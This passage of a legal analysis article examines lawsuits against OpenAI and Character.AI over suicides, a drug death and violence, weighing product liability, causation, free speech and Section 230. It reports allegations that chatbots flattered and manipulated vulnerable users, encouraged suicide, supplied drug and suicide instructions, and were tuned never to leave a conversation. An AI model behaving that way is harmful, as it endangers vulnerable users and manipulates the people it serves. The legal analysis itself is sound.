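Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own independent act too. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse. Evidence of encouragement can therefore support a complaint about instructions. If the chatbot spent months changing what the user believed, the company will find it harder to argue that the user freely chose to act on the instructions. Hart and Honoré made much the same exception for people who act because they were threatened or lied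 to.

### Why claimants sue over a defective product

Aiding and abetting, incitement and assisting suicide all depend on what somebody knew or intended. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which AI can't have at this point. Strict product liability avoids this problem because a court examines the product's condition rather than anyone's intent. Since January 2026, a California statute has also barred developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation in other ways.

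The family's amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, by Edelson PC, makes seven claims, none of which requires proof that ChatGPT wanted Adam to die. The first two are for strict product liability. The others are two negligence claims, a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue a claim that the dead person could have brought.

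The complaint attributes ChatGPT's influence to design choices, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability. It also alleges that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions on suicide shortly before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. Instead of refusing, the model was allegedly told not to encourage self-harm but also never to "change or quit the conversation". According to the complaint, OpenAI loosened the rules again in February 2025, and Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing suggests a link, but he might have written more because he was getting worse.

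California has two main tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is one of the family's arguments, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A product fails the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible. California lets claimants in strict liability cases use a manufacturer's later fixes as evidence. This could include OpenAI's changes since Adam died, because the company has reported large improvements in how its models handle emotional reliance and suicide.

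But the families must first show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability, as The San Francisco Focal explains. Courts have usually treated software as a service and have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It distinguished the encyclopedia from charts for pilots, which other courts had treated as products because they work more like a compass.

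ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* describes a pending suit that resembles the mushroom case. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege that ChatGPT recommended the combination of drugs that killed him and didn't warn him of the risk. OpenAI could argue that the answer was like a page in an encyclopedia, while the parents could argue that it was more like a pilot's chart because ChatGPT allegedly produced it for his particular situation.

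Garcia v. Character Technologies suggests that a court might apply product liability to defects in an AI app but not to what the app says. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to continue, but only if they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

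That line may help claims about influence more than claims about instructions, the reverse of the result in Minnesota. Flattery, memory and a humanlike persona are features of the app, while an answer about a drug looks more like information. But a lawyer can also attribute dangerous instructions to a missing filter. And a company can reply that the supposed defect is expression, because a flattering design harms people only through the words it produces.

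Some families who lose on the product question could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove carelessness, which is harder. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court rejected product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim continue.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product and medically recognized psychological harm as damage. It does not count information as a product, so European courts may have to distinguish software from the information it provides, as the judge in Garcia did.

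### The cases so far

| Case | What a court has decided | What the parties still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Most claims could proceed; the parties settled before trial | Whether the app caused the death |
| Raine | No reported ruling on liability | Defect, causation and the user's choice |
| Soelberg (federal) | The case need not wait for the state case | Whether ChatGPT caused his suicide |
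| Jane Doe | The account stays blocked for now | Whether OpenAI knew enough to act sooner |
| Florida State | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss | Duty to warn, foreseeability and free speech |
| Florida and eight other states | No reported ruling on liability | Whether OpenAI misled the public about safety |

The Garcia ruling came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The judge also let claims against Google and Character.AI's two founders continue. Tech Justice Law, which represented the mother, says it sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant help to the app and actually knew of its dangers. The claim against Google resembles the aiding question in Taamneh, except that the alleged wrongdoer receiving help was a chatbot company instead of a terrorist group. Character.AI agreed to settle the Garcia suit and others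 in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury considered causation.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let both Soelberg suits continue. OpenAI had relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to step aside when a state court is hearing a similar case. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, The Answer San Diego reports. He did not rule on defects, free speech or whether ChatGPT caused a death. The state suit also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, according to Fortune (2025), so it may test how far responsibility extends beyond the developer.

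San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is also procedural. It put suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco before one judge. The court coordinated twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and more have joined since. Coordination makes it more likely that one decision on the product question will affect many families, but it doesn't mean that any of their claims are sound.

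State governments have chosen a different route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits with the same lawyers and much of the same text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states' evidence includes an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+.

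The states allege harm through both channels, saying ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. But they mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public. To prove deception, a state usually doesn't have to show that a particular conversation caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The state may also avoid much of the free-speech dispute, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. However, such suits often lead to penalties and court orders rather than compensation for the families.

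### Free speech

Chatbot companies have argued that their models' outputs are legally speech. The constitutional scholar Eugene Volokh supported Character.AI in the Garcia case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to share it. He told McHugh about Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court upheld an American's right to receive foreign mail that the government considered communist propaganda. On this argument, users have a right to receive a chatbot's output even though the chatbot itself has no rights. Volokh worries that liability would interfere with people who have legitimate reasons for their questions, and he asks who would decide which speech is likely to lead to violence.

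California's courts have accepted a similar defense. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), parents sued Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their 19-year-old son listened to Osbourne's music and killed himself. A state appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit. But Osbourne's songs were the same for every listener, whereas ChatGPT can adjust its reply to what a user has just written about suicide.

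Jay Edelson, whose firm represents the Raine family, calls the companies' defense "really weak". He argues that a person can be responsible for encouraging someone to die by suicide, and that what ChatGPT did to its users was closer to coercion. Carter partly supports him, but Melchert-Dinkel supports the companies on encouragement, though not on instructions. Edelson's argument is therefore strongest for conversations like Adam Raine's, which allegedly included both encouragement and instructions.

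In *Garcia*, the judge agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the defense open for later. The issue has come up again in Florida, where a widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting argues that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

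A claimant could still win even if the output is speech, as Paladin's book plainly was. The parties would then dispute whether a particular answer falls within an exception to free-speech protection, and whether a court can regulate features such as memory and flattery without regulating what the chatbot says.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by someone else. This is why people usually can't sue a social media company over a user's post. The protection doesn't cover information that the company helped create.

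Supporters of applying Section 230 to chatbots can argue that a model assembles its answers from text that other people wrote, in response to the user's prompt. A chatbot that quotes a web page and links to it looks much like a search engine. Opponents answer that a model normally composes new sentences, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating them. Volokh takes this side despite his views on free speech, arguing in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that Section 230 doesn't protect a company against claims over what its own AI program composes.

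The law seems a poor fit for encouragement, because no third party provided the message when a chatbot tells a lonely user that nobody else has ever seen the real him. It fits some instructions better, such as a method the chatbot copied from a website.

The two defenses also conflict, because a company that calls an answer its own protected speech makes it harder to argue that somebody else provided the information. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), which concerned a girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech and refused to apply Section 230. Volokh's argument from listeners' rights partly avoids the conflict because it doesn't depend on the company being the speaker.

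### Rulings that would settle the open questions

Federal law determines whether a chatbot's output is protected speech and whether Section 230 covers it. Only the US Supreme Court could settle these questions nationwide, and a case would probably take years to reach it. An early ruling in the Florida State litigation could still be influential, particularly if the judge separated the alleged planning advice from the alleged encouragement.

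Each state decides for itself whether ChatGPT is a product. A decision by the California Supreme Court would settle the question for the coordinated cases, but courts in Florida or Iowa could disagree. Legislators could act sooner, as the European Union did. A duty to report dangerous users also depends mainly on state law, and the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases may first have to decide whether California's or British Columbia's law applies.

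Courts will have to decide case by case whether a user's own choice breaks the chain of causation. An appeals court could set the test, such as whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in the decision or whether it left the user unable to decide freely. A jury would then have to apply that test to one person's messages. The case of the Daniel who ran the servers would be difficult on every element. His former employer would have to show that the chatbot's flattery was a defect, that he wouldn't have turned against the company without it, and that he hadn't simply chosen to act, even though he knew exactly what he was doing. The employer might also have to show that deleted records count as damaged property, because product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.
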